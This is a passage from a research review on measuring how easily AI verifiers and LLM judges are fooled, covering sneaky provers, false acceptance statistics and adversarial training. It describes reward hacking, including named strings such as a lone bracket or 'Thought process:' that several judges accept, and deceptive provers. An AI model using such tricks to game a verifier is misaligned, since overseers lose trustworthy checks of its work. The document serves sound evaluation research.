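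Feng and colleagues estimate the rate for many attempts from a smaller number of attempts. They assume the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The rate for N attempts is approximately 1 − C·N^(−α) when N is large, where C and α come from the fitted curve. From 100 attempts per request, the best version of their method predicted the rate for 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The formula approaches 100% as N grows, so it would eventually overstate the risk from a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer on some problems. It also assumes the attacker learns nothing between attempts.

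### Counting training steps until an exploit

A tester can also compare verifiers by attack effort, training a sneaky prover against each one and recording how many steps it needs to find wrong answers that the verifier rates highly. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness in terms of the false acceptance rate, but for their model verifiers they mainly report the number of training steps an attack takes, along with a ranking test. They do not give a false acceptance rate at a stated threshold. Kim and Lee likewise infer robustness from the extra steps their sneaky translator needed.

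Kirchner and colleagues' criteria for a successful attack depend on the reward:

- **Signed relative and correctness-gated rewards:** 95% of the sneaky prover's answers are wrong, and its wrong solutions have an average verifier score as high as that of the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round.
- **Reward from the verifier score alone:** the prover's accuracy falls below 0.2.

The search for exploits stopped after 8,000 steps. If a run produced no exploit by then, it shows only that the attack needs more than 8,000 steps. If three runs take 2,000, 3,000 and more than 8,000 steps, a tester can report the median of 3,000 but cannot calculate a mean.

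Suppose verifier A gives correct helpful solutions an average score of 0.86. After 1,000 steps, it gives the sneaky prover's wrong solutions an average of 0.30. This is the prover from the example, so the verifier already accepts 12% of its wrong solutions, but the attack has not yet succeeded by the criterion for that reward. After 3,000 steps, the wrong solutions also average 0.86 and 96% of the prover's answers are wrong, so the attack succeeds.

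Equal averages do not determine the false acceptance rate either. Kirchner and colleagues' scores have no upper limit, so a few very high scores can raise an average. If every correct solution scores 2, while 80% of the wrong ones score 0 and 20% score 10, both groups average 2. A threshold of 1 would accept every correct solution and only 20% of the wrong ones. The criterion for the score-only attack does not use the verifier's scores. It relies on the prover's training, which rewarded only those scores, so a prover that drifts into wrong answers has presumably found some that score well.

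Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues have their model answer each of 100 evaluation problems twice. They count the outputs that use a particular trick, pass the judge, and are wrong according to a checker hidden from the model. They define an exploit as beginning when the share of such outputs is at least five percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive evaluations. Measuring the rise from the start keeps the judge's ordinary errors from counting as an exploit, and requiring two evaluations guards against a chance fluctuation. The share is of all 200 outputs, not just the wrong ones, so it is lower than a false acceptance rate whenever some outputs are correct.

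Their results also show that the number of steps until the first exploit depends on how often the prover tries a trick, as well as on the verifier. They fine-tuned the model beforehand to produce 14 known tricks at chosen frequencies. For each trick, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it to get the expected number of rewarded uses per step. In the runs where an exploit appeared, doubling this number roughly halved the steps. A very weak verifier can therefore look robust if the prover rarely tries the tricks it would accept.

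The choice of problems also affects whether an exploit appears. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the model. An exploit appeared only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and only on the easy problems in none. When few honest attempts succeed, an accepted trick stands out more within its batch, so training reinforces it more strongly. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, which may have contributed to the difference.

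Attack effort is easier to compare by the number of solutions the verifier has scored than by the number of training steps, because steps can differ between laboratories. In these experiments, each step covered 256 solutions, so a full run of 300 steps sent the verifier 76,800 solutions. Another laboratory might use 32 or 4,000 solutions per step and a different learning rate. The number of solutions scored still does not capture differences in the attacker's ability.

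### Picking the best of n

In the ranking test, the verifier scores n solutions to the same problem, half of them correct. The result is the share of problems on which the highest-scoring solution is correct, which Kirchner and colleagues call balanced best-of-n accuracy. Because half the solutions are always correct, guessing gives 50% for any n, and a prover can't raise the result just by being right more often.

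The result usually gets more sensitive to rare errors as n grows. Suppose each wrong solution has a 5% chance of scoring above every correct one, and otherwise scores below them all. Verifier A then picks a correct solution with probability 0.95^(n/2), which is 95% for n = 2, 77% for n = 10 and 36% for n = 40.

This test compares scores only within a problem, so high accuracy does not imply a low false acceptance rate. A verifier that gives every correct solution 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 has perfect balanced best-of-n accuracy but accepts every solution at a threshold of 0.50.

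The wrong solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' version are also natural errors, because they come from the helpful prover. In each round, the researchers tested the current verifier on the current helpful prover's solutions, so an improvement could mean that the verifier got better or that the solutions became easier to judge. Testing every verifier on the same solutions would separate the two explanations.

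The test also leaves out problems that the prover almost always or almost never solves. Kirchner and colleagues drew up to 2,560 solutions per problem and kept only problems with at least n/2 correct and at least n/2 wrong solutions. When they prepared their human experiment, about a third of the problems in each round had 128 sampled solutions that were all correct or all wrong. More problems drop out as n grows, so results for different values of n may come from different sets of problems.

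### What discarding correct answers does to the mix

In the example with verifier A, the sneaky prover wrote five wrong solutions to every problem. A more common method is to draw a fixed number of solutions per problem and discard the correct ones, which gives more weight to problems the prover often gets wrong.

Suppose there are 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong solutions on easy problems and 20% on hard ones. Two attackers write ten solutions to each problem.

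| | Wrong on easy problems | Wrong on hard problems | Accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 220 | 11% |
| Attacker 2 | 200 | 1,000 | 204 | 17% |

Attacker 2 accidentally answers most of the easy problems correctly. Its wrong solutions are no more deceptive than Attacker 1's on easy or hard problems, and the verifier accepts fewer of them in total. Its false acceptance rate is still higher, because a larger share of its wrong solutions are to hard problems, where the verifier accepts wrong solutions more often.

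Averaging the rates for each problem gives 11% for both attackers, provided each problem still has at least one wrong solution. Problems without one have no rate, and the tester should report how many there are. The tester can also divide the number of accepted wrong solutions by the number of all solutions the attacker wrote, which gives 11.0% and 10.2% for the two attackers. This figure suits a developer who wants to know how often an attacker does damage, because it counts accidentally correct solutions as harmless.

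The same selection can leave very little data when a prover is strong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests without a deceptive instruction, the prover gave only eight wrong first answers to 198 questions, and the verifier accepted three. That is a false acceptance rate of 37.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues reported the counts and said eight answers were too few for a stable estimate.

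### How precise is the rate?

Suppose a verifier accepts none of 300 wrong solutions, one to each of 300 independently chosen problems. Its measured false acceptance rate is zero, and the usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), also gives zero, even though the true rate is still uncertain. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no acceptances would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the upper 95% bound is about 1%. With no acceptances in n independent trials, the bound is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

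Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not show that a drug is safe, and advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked. Similarly, the 1% bound for a verifier applies only to the attacker tested, on problems like those in the test. A better attacker could have a much higher success rate.

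Repeated attempts on one problem are not independent, because a verifier that accepts one wrong answer to a problem is likely to accept another. If the 300 solutions were five attempts on each of 60 problems, and all five attempts on a problem got the same verdict, the test would contain only 60 independent trials and the upper bound would be about 5%.

The same issue affects the 12% rate for verifier A. Treating the 1,000 solutions as independent gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage point and a 95% interval from about 10% to 14%. But suppose that, of the 50 problems with an accepted solution, ten had all five accepted, ten had three, ten had two and twenty had one. The standard error calculated from the 200 problem-level rates is then 1.8 points, and the 95% interval is about 8% to 16%. In that case, the 1,000 solutions estimate the rate only about as precisely as 320 independent ones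 would.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes clustered standard errors, which make this correction for any group of related questions. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. Correlation within a problem also affects verifiers used in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a checker's failures on eight solutions to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of that correlation. At 0.53, eight solutions provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

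Adding problems therefore reduces the standard error more than adding attempts per problem. In the example, even unlimited attempts on the same 200 problems would lower it only from 1.8 to about 1.7 points, while five attempts on each of 400 problems would lower it to about 1.3. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

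None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model ten times against the same judge, changing only the random seed. In five of the runs the model collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted. A tester who trained only one attacker would have had an even chance of missing that weakness, however many problems the test contained. To include this variation, Lyu and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole training runs.

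### Comparing two attackers

When two attackers face the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. Zhang and colleagues did this with McNemar's test for their two deceptive provers, which got 12 and 18 wrong answers accepted on the same 198 questions. The test ignores the questions on which both provers succeeded or both failed. If the provers are equally good, each remaining question is as likely to favour one as the other.

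The reported p-value of 0.307 implies that the verifier accepted only the strategic prover's answer on 15 questions, only the other prover's on 9, and both answers on 3. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would happen by chance about 31% of the time.

When two attackers are tested on the same problems, the evidence that one is stronger depends on how many successes they share as well as on their totals. Suppose one attacker succeeds on 20 of 200 problems and another on 32. If they share 18 successes, the problems where only one succeeded split 14 to 2, and the p-value is about 0.004. If they share only 3, the split is 29 to 17 and the p-value is about 0.10. With several attempts per problem, the tester can average each attacker's attempts on each problem and then analyse the differences between those averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining pairing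 with such averaging can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments.

When two verifiers are compared using solutions from an attacker trained against one of them, that one will tend to look worse. It is fairer to train a new attacker against each verifier with the same budget and test both attackers on the same problems.

A tester who tries many attackers and reports the strongest will also tend to overstate its rate. Suppose 20 attackers each have a true rate of 5%, and the tester tries each on 200 independent problems. The highest measured rate will typically be about 8% by chance alone. The tester is right to look for the strongest attacker, because soundness concerns that attacker, but should measure its rate again on new problems.

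### What a report must state

Gupta and Joshi found verifier error rates hard to compare across studies and proposed a reporting protocol. Almost all the rates they collected came from fixed sets of outputs. For a rate measured under attack, a reader also needs to know what the attacker could do:

- **Verifier:** the model version, prompt, sampling settings and threshold, and how the tester chose the threshold.
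- **Attacker:** the starting model, its instructions and reward, whether it had the right answers or the verifier's scores, and how many training runs the tester made.
- **Attack budget:** the training steps, the solutions per step, and any queries to the verifier during the test.
- **Problems:** their source, number and difficulty, and which of them the verifier or attacker had already seen.
- **Ground truth:** how the tester labelled answers, whether a right answer with faulty reasoning counted as wrong, and how often a recheck found label errors for each attacker.
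- **Attempts:** the number per problem, the sampling temperature, whether one acceptance in k counted as success, and the treatment of unreadable outputs.
- **Counts:** the wrong solutions read and accepted, the correct ones discarded, and the problems left without a wrong solution.
- **Comparison and precision:** the true acceptance rate at the same threshold, with the source of the correct solutions, and intervals that allow for repeated attempts on one problem.

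## Do ordinary mistakes understate how easily a verifier can be fooled?

A verifier could accept few natural errors and still accept most of a sneaky prover's wrong answers. The sneaky prover is rewarded most for the wrong answers that the verifier scores highest, while a model trying to answer correctly does not choose its mistakes. How far the two acceptance rates differ depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts and whether the prover can find them.

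### Choosing among wrong answers

Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of natural errors. A prover writes 100 wrong answers to each problem and submits the one with the highest score. If every wrong answer has an independent 2% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every wrong answer to 2% of the problems and rejects every wrong answer to the rest. The prover then succeeds on only 2% of problems. A test with one natural error per problem would give about 2% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. If half of the false acceptances come from problems that the verifier always misjudges and the other half are independent, the prover still succeeds on 64% of problems.

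A prover can exploit a verifier more easily when acceptance depends on the kind of mistake rather than on the problem. A verifier that skips over divisions would accept the paint solution with the faulty division but reject the one that leaves out the living room. A prover that tries several mistakes will find that the verifier accepts faulty divisions, and can then use them in other problems. If the verifier has only misunderstood one problem, the prover gains much less, because the weakness does not carry over to others.

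Real verifiers fall in between. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. This agreement suggests that acceptance depends heavily on the particular answer or problem, but it doesn't show whether a different wrong answer to the same problem would also pass. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), the source of the 0.53 correlation between a checker's errors on the same problem, reports a correlation of 0.66 for a larger model's solutions.

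A tester who ignores this kind of clustering and predicts an attacker's success from an average acceptance rate can be badly wrong. Iyengar gives an example from solving problems, where the arithmetic is the same. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% success rate per attempt on a set of 128 problems. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts each. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems.

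Testing on natural errors can also miss a weakness almost entirely. Suppose the verifier accepts 85% of errors of a certain kind and 2% of all others, and only one natural error in 10,000 is of that kind. The false acceptance rate on natural errors is then 2.01%, barely above the 2% it would be without the weakness. If a prover learned to give only answers of that kind, the false acceptance rate would be 85%.

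### Accurate judges that accept empty answers

Lyu and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in language-model judges. These judges had an easier job than most because they only had to compare a model's answer with the known right one. Six of the seven judges graded 1,000 ordinary answers, half of them right and half wrong, from the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.99.

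The researchers then gave the judges 14 kinds of answer that contain no solution, on 471 problems. These included a lone opening bracket, the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that some theorems prove the answer correct. The table covers the four judges in the main part of the study. The last column counts the training runs on hard problems in which the model learned to use one of these tricks.

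| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Empty answers accepted | Runs in which a trick took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.985 | None on more than 0.4% of problems | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.979 | Bracket 63%, "Thought process:" 61% | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.967 | Appeal to theorems 90% | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.933 | Bracket 13%, "Thought process:" 37% | 1 of 3 |

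R1-Distill-Verifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, so it accepted at most 4.2% of the ordinary wrong answers, yet it accepted a bracket as the answer on 63% of problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another judge, accepted at most 2.6% of ordinary wrong answers but accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems.

Newer and larger judges can have the same flaw. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted the bracket on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the other strings. Lyu and colleagues did not measure its balanced accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B, also released in 2026, accepted each string on at most 1.5% of problems.

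Other researchers have found similar rates. Gupta and Joshi report the average rates at which judges in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* accepted such answers: 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, about two-thirds for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for GPT-o1. In another study they cite, simple patterns fooled text-generating verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers trained as classifiers resisted them.

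A test on natural errors misses this weakness because models almost never give such answers when trying to solve a problem. Of 174,760 responses that Lyu and colleagues sampled from the original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only 19 fell into any of the 14 kinds, or about one in 9,200. A judge that accepted all 19 would have nearly the same measured accuracy as one that rejected them.

The same rarity can keep a model from learning the tricks. With 256 responses per training step, even a judge that accepted every trick would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 of them per step. The researchers call a trick's expected number of rewarded uses per step its exposure. In the main runs, a trick took hold only if its exposure at the start was at least 1.92, about 70 times what the natural rate would give. In three control runs with the model's natural habits, no trick took hold within 300 steps.

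Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the tricks before the main training. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter with the 14 empty answers, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares so that every trick had each share once.

A trick took hold in 12 of the 33 seeded main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 of those runs was it also the trick the judge accepted most often, and in only 2 was it the trick the model produced most often.

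Six further runs tested this more directly, with only two seeded tricks that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one run, the judge accepted the appeal to authority on 61% of problems and the appeal to theorems on 90%. But the model used the appeal to authority in 2.1% of its responses and the appeal to theorems in 0.6%, so their exposures were 3.3 and 1.4. The appeal to authority took hold at step 60. The trick with the higher exposure also came first in the other five runs.

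Exposure predicts only which trick takes hold first. In four of the six runs, the first trick to take hold was the one the judge accepted less often, and in three of those four the other trick later replaced it. A short attack can therefore end after the prover has found one weakness but before it finds a worse one. Blocking one trick may not help much. When the researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one trick, another took hold in each.

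The clearest case of accuracy on natural errors giving the wrong ranking is the comparison between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and R1-Distill-Verifier, a version that other researchers fine-tuned to be a better verifier. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers. But on hard problems, models trained against it learned to exploit it in all three runs, while models trained against the original from the same starting weights did so in only one.

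Because of the seeding, these results do not show how often an ordinary model would discover the tricks. They also cover only one small model and tricks that were already known. But the acceptance rates do not depend on the seeding, and anyone who knows that a judge accepts a bracket on 63% of problems can submit one without training anything.

### One judge, before and after training

Empty answers are an extreme case, since a simple rule could reject most of them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compared natural and optimized errors that look like real solutions. Qwen3 models answered grade-school math problems and judged their own answers without an answer key. Training then made the answers they had accepted more likely and the ones they had rejected less likely. The models had to answer in a short format that suppressed reasoning, which kept their accuracy low and left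 many wrong answers to study.

Zhou froze each model's original judge and had it score the model's wrong answers from before and after training. On 128 problems, the judge's false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one. The number of wrong answers barely changed. The judge that was strictest on natural errors ended with the highest rate, but the judges can't be compared cleanly because each scored a different model's answers.

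On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after Zhou trained the model on the judge's approval. In one run, its false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 91%, which made it almost useless for telling that model's right answers from its wrong ones. As a control, Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the known answers. The gap between the judge's approval rate and the model's accuracy then stayed almost the same, so the increase in false acceptance came from rewarding the judge's approval.

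The new errors fooled more than one judge. Gemma-3-12B, which played no part in the training, accepted 76% of the original wrong answers and 92% of the later ones. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose only from 48% to 57%. The accepted wrong answers had become shorter on average, so the model had not simply learned to write more.

These judges were vulnerable because they saw the proposed answer before working anything out. Even when prompted to recompute the answer, they still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When they had to commit to their own answer first, they accepted 1.2%. Committing first works only if the judge can solve the problem, which is realistic for grade-school mathematics but less so when a verifier checks a much stronger model.

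Natural errors still partly indicated the risk. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers, it accepted only 13% of the wrong ones at the start, and training widened the gap between its approval and its accuracy less than for the Qwen models. Zhou found that multiplying the natural false acceptance rate by the share of answers that were wrong ranked the settings roughly in order of risk, but did not predict how high the false acceptance rate would go.

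### Deceivers that did worse than honest mistakes

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, seem to point the other way. They used a protocol that Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) designed in *Trust but Verify*. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives an answer and supports it with three to five claims. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, can accept the answer, reject it or question the weakest claim. The exchange can last up to 12 turns.

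When the prover was trying to answer correctly, its first answer was wrong on 47 questions, and the verifier accepted 7 of those answers (14.9%). The two deceptive provers defended a wrong answer to all 198 questions, and the verifier accepted a smaller share of their answers. It accepted 12 (6.1%) from the prover given the plain instruction and 18 (9.1%) from the one given the strategic instruction.

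Part of the difference may be chance. The 95% interval for 7 successes in 47 is about 7% to 28%. If the samples were independent, a difference at least as large as the one between 7 in 47 and 12 in 198 would arise by chance about 6% of the time, or about 28% of the time if the second rate were 18 in 198. The natural rate may also vary between runs or versions of the protocol. For the same two models and questions, Sedoc and colleagues report that the verifier accepted the original answer on 77% of questions and that 84.2% of these answers were right. That would mean about 24 accepted wrong answers instead of 7.

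The two rates also cover different questions. The 47 natural errors are on questions the prover found hard, and a smaller verifier from the same family probably found many of them hard too. The deceivers also had to defend wrong answers to the 151 questions the prover normally gets right, where the verifier may know enough to object. If the verifier accepted a deceiver's answers on 15% of the 47 hard questions and 3% of the other 151, the deceiver would succeed on about 12 of the 198, which matches the result for the plain instruction. It would be as convincing as the honest prover on the hard questions, but its overall rate would be less than half the honest prover's. Comparing the provers on the same 47 questions would show whether the difference in questions explains the gap, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

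Evidence is mixed on whether verifiers accept more wrong answers when questions are harder. The same verifier accepted 32.1% of the same prover's natural errors on Humanity's Last Exam, about twice its rate on GPQA, which is much easier. But *Variation in Verification* measured difficulty by how often a range of models solved each problem, and found no consistent relationship between difficulty and the share of wrong answers that verifiers reject. Harder problems mainly made verifiers reject more correct answers.

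The high natural rate is more surprising because Zhang and colleagues count a wrong first answer as accepted only if the prover keeps it to the end. An honest prover can change its mind when the verifier questions a claim, which lowers its rate, but the deceivers never switched to the correct answer.

More importantly, nobody optimized the deceivers against this verifier. They could respond to the verifier within a conversation, but they had only one conversation per question and learned nothing from the verdicts on other questions. A prover that could restart the conversation ten times on each question might do much better, unless the verdict depended only on the question. The experiment does show that instructing a model to deceive is not enough to make its errors more convincing than its honest mistakes.

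### Code tests that accept wrong programs

Training against a flawed verifier does not always make its errors more common either. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. Five runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task, and five rewarded programs that passed a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps, and Zhang had decided on the main hypotheses and how to test them in advance.

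The original tests rewarded some apparently wrong programs from the start of training. Among the programs that passed them, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter, with no clear upward trend. These are percentages of accepted programs rather than of wrong programs, so they aren't false acceptance rates, but they would have risen if the model had learned to exploit the tests.

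Samples taken before training also predicted where the errors would occur. On the 77 tasks where Zhang had already seen programs pass the original tests but fail the extra ones, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. The untrained model mostly produced the same characteristic wrong outputs as the trained one, so training seems to have kept existing errors rather than created new ones.

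A program that fails an extra test may still be correct, because some of the extra tests are defective. Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 apparent false acceptances under written rules that a person had checked, and confirmed that 47.57% of the programs were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. For two other small models, the figures were 45.37% and 62.78%.

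The share did not grow in those models either. New runs of 800 steps also showed no growth, although for one of the two models the test would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points. Performance on new tasks hardly suffered. After 400 steps, the first model trained on the original tests was 0.2 percentage points behind the one trained on the extra tests.

This result arises partly because a correct program and a wrong one that passes the tests receive the same reward. When both appear among the eight attempts at a task, training does not push towards the wrong one. It did sometimes push towards wrong programs, since in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests. This was not enough to make such programs more common overall.

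For a small model in ordinary training, natural errors were therefore a good guide to what the tests would later accept. A sneaky prover earns nothing for a correct program, so it has to look for wrong ones that pass. Rajan's prompted attackers, which could read the tests, got wrong patches accepted on a fifth to more than half of the tasks in a different benchmark. Weak tests can be open to attack even if a model rewarded only for passing them does not learn to exploit them.

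### Mistakes of stronger models

A natural error rate also depends on whose mistakes the tester collected. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared models on problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the difference was not simply due to stronger models facing harder problems. Nobody had asked either model to deceive, yet this increase is larger than any that Zhou found from training against a judge.

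*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in three leading models of that year. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked one another's solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. All three spotted errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest, more easily than errors by the other two.

Zhang's study of code tests includes a similar comparison, again using programs that the original tests had wrongly accepted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored programs without running them. It scored the correct program above the wrong one about 89% of the time when the small trained model had written the wrong one, but only 62% of the time when it had written the wrong one itself. Guessing would give 50%. A second large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, fell from 79% to 64%. When the two large models judged each other's programs, the results stayed between 59% and 64%. The lower scores therefore seem to come from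 the stronger models' errors being harder to detect, not from the models favoring their own work, although their programs also differed from the small model's in other ways.

Some of the increase may come from where the threshold is set. Iyengar also found that verifiers accept more wrong programs from stronger models, on three sets of programming problems. For verifiers that give a score, however, he attributes the trend to a threshold that no longer suits the new model's solutions. A tester could then recover some of the lost accuracy by choosing a new threshold, unless the scores no longer separate right solutions from wrong ones.

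A false acceptance rate measured on an older model's mistakes can therefore be too low for a newer model that is trying to be right. If the newer model is instead trying to deceive the verifier, the old rate may not account for either the stronger model's subtler errors or its search for the verifier's weaknesses.

### When natural errors understate the risk

Natural errors understate the risk only if the verifier has weaknesses that ordinary mistakes seldom expose. Lyu and colleagues found that none of the 14 known tricks worked well on xVerify, and no trick became established in any run against it, even with seeding. The acceptance rate must also have room to rise. It has little if the verifier already accepts 90% of a strong model's natural errors, but a verifier that accepts 2% could be anywhere from nearly sound to almost completely unreliable.

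The prover must also be able to find the weakness. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they reviewed that the prover's ability to do so matters more than how often the verifier makes mistakes. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained six models on another model's outputs, 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of the six learned to use it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four used it little or not at all. A natural error rate can therefore be a fair guide to how often a weak model will fool the verifier in a short training run, but a poor guide to how often an attacker who already knows the exploit will.

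In ordinary training, an accepted error must also do better than the model's honest attempts. The method that Lyu and colleagues used compares each response with seven others to the same problem. If a share q of the eight responses earn a reward, each of those receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

The advantage is 1.9 when q is 20%, about the rate on their hard problems, and 0.7 when q is 65%, about the rate on their easy ones. A trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time would earn rewards more often than the average response to a hard problem, but less often than the average response to an easy one. In one of the runs with a blocked trick, the model did not adopt the next trick in order of exposure, probably because the judge accepted it on only 30% of problems, compared with 26% for the model's ordinary answers.

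The reward for a sneaky prover removes most of this competition, because correct answers no longer earn reward. The sneaky prover can therefore expose weaknesses that a model in ordinary training would pass over, including those on easy problems. This makes it a better test of soundness, but the false acceptance rate it produces may be higher than any a developer would see in ordinary training.

A weak attack can also give a lower rate than natural errors do, as on GPQA. A deceptive prover can give the same wrong answers as an honest one, so if the class of provers includes both, the higher of the two rates is the better lower bound on the soundness error. On those questions, the higher rate is the 14.9% for natural errors, though it is uncertain because the sample is only 47. Reporting only the 6.1% or the 9.1% would make the verifier look harder to fool than the natural errors suggest.

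## Do verifiers trained on sneaky solutions become harder to fool?

A developer who finds wrong solutions that a verifier accepts can label them as wrong and train a new verifier on them. Researchers call this adversarial training, and Kirchner and colleagues' training loop does a version of it in each round. In most of the experiments, it made verifiers better at resisting provers like the ones that supplied the training solutions. The gains were smaller, and sometimes close to zero, against attackers that used other methods.

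### New provers against finished verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues attacked the finished verifiers with new sneaky-only provers, using each of the three rewards. They wanted to rule out that the sneaky role had slowed down in later rounds only because it shared weights with the helpful one. The signed reward was used in the original training, so attacks with it tested whether the gain remained without shared weights. The correctness-gated reward tested a different way of training a sneaky prover, and the score-only reward tested plain optimization for a high score.

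The attacks targeted verifiers of several sizes from five rounds and ran for up to 8,000 steps each. They generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. No attack succeeded after round 0 against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but the signed and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4 against verifiers with a thousandth.

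This is good evidence that the verifiers had learned more than to recognise the old provers. Each new prover could adapt to the finished verifier, so it would probably have found a way to fool one that had only memorised earlier tricks. However, the new provers were similar to those used in training. They came from the same model family, learned by the same kind of reinforcement learning and worked on the same kind of problem, and one had the same reward. That fits Kirchner and colleagues' definition of soundness, which covers only provers from the helpful prover's family. The results don't show how the verifiers would do against someone who searches for odd strings of text or can read the verifier's weights. The researchers call their attacks "far from complete" and recommend adding both of these kinds of attack.

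Another of their experiments suggests that robustness depends partly on the attack used in training. Verifiers trained on solutions from score-only provers generally became harder to exploit with the score-only reward, but they became harder to exploit with the other two rewards only in some cases.

Balanced best-of-n accuracy also rose over the rounds, but because that test uses natural errors, the attacks are better evidence of resistance to deception.

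### Verifiers that did not improve

The benefit depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded after round 0 |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds |

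With the smallest verifier, the solutions degenerated. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The prover's solution contains repeated promises to define useful notation, turns the ages into dollars and ends with a total of 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this limited may be unable to check solutions at all. When the verifier is as large as the prover, the two models are so similar that the sneaky prover may easily simulate the verifier's mistakes.

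Poor tuning could also explain these failures. One important setting was how much of the verifier's training data came from each earlier round. The researchers chose it by checking whether robustness increased over the rounds for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, then used it for the other sizes. That verifier's increase in robustness may therefore be partly due to how the setting was chosen, and the smallest and largest verifiers might have done better with different settings. The setting was not tuned for the verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, which had the strongest result.

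Training with the correctness-gated reward did not make the verifier steadily harder to fool either. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool it fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5. The suspected cause is the difference in style between the two roles.

### Learning the style instead of the errors

After the first round, most correct solutions in the verifier's training data come from the helpful role and most wrong ones from the sneaky role. If the two roles write differently, the verifier can predict correctness from style alone.

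Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model, called a discriminator, to tell the roles apart, and its results show how easy this shortcut is. With the signed reward, its AUC ("area under the curve", the chance that it ranks a random pair of solutions correctly) fell from nearly 1 in the first round to about 0.5 in the last, which is no better than guessing, but it stayed high with the correctness-gated reward.

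The discriminator was very small, so it probably relied on surface features. Kirchner and colleagues argue that once such a model can separate the roles completely, further solutions from those roles do little to make the verifier more robust. An AUC near 0.5 is encouraging, but a larger verifier might still pick up differences in style that the discriminator missed.

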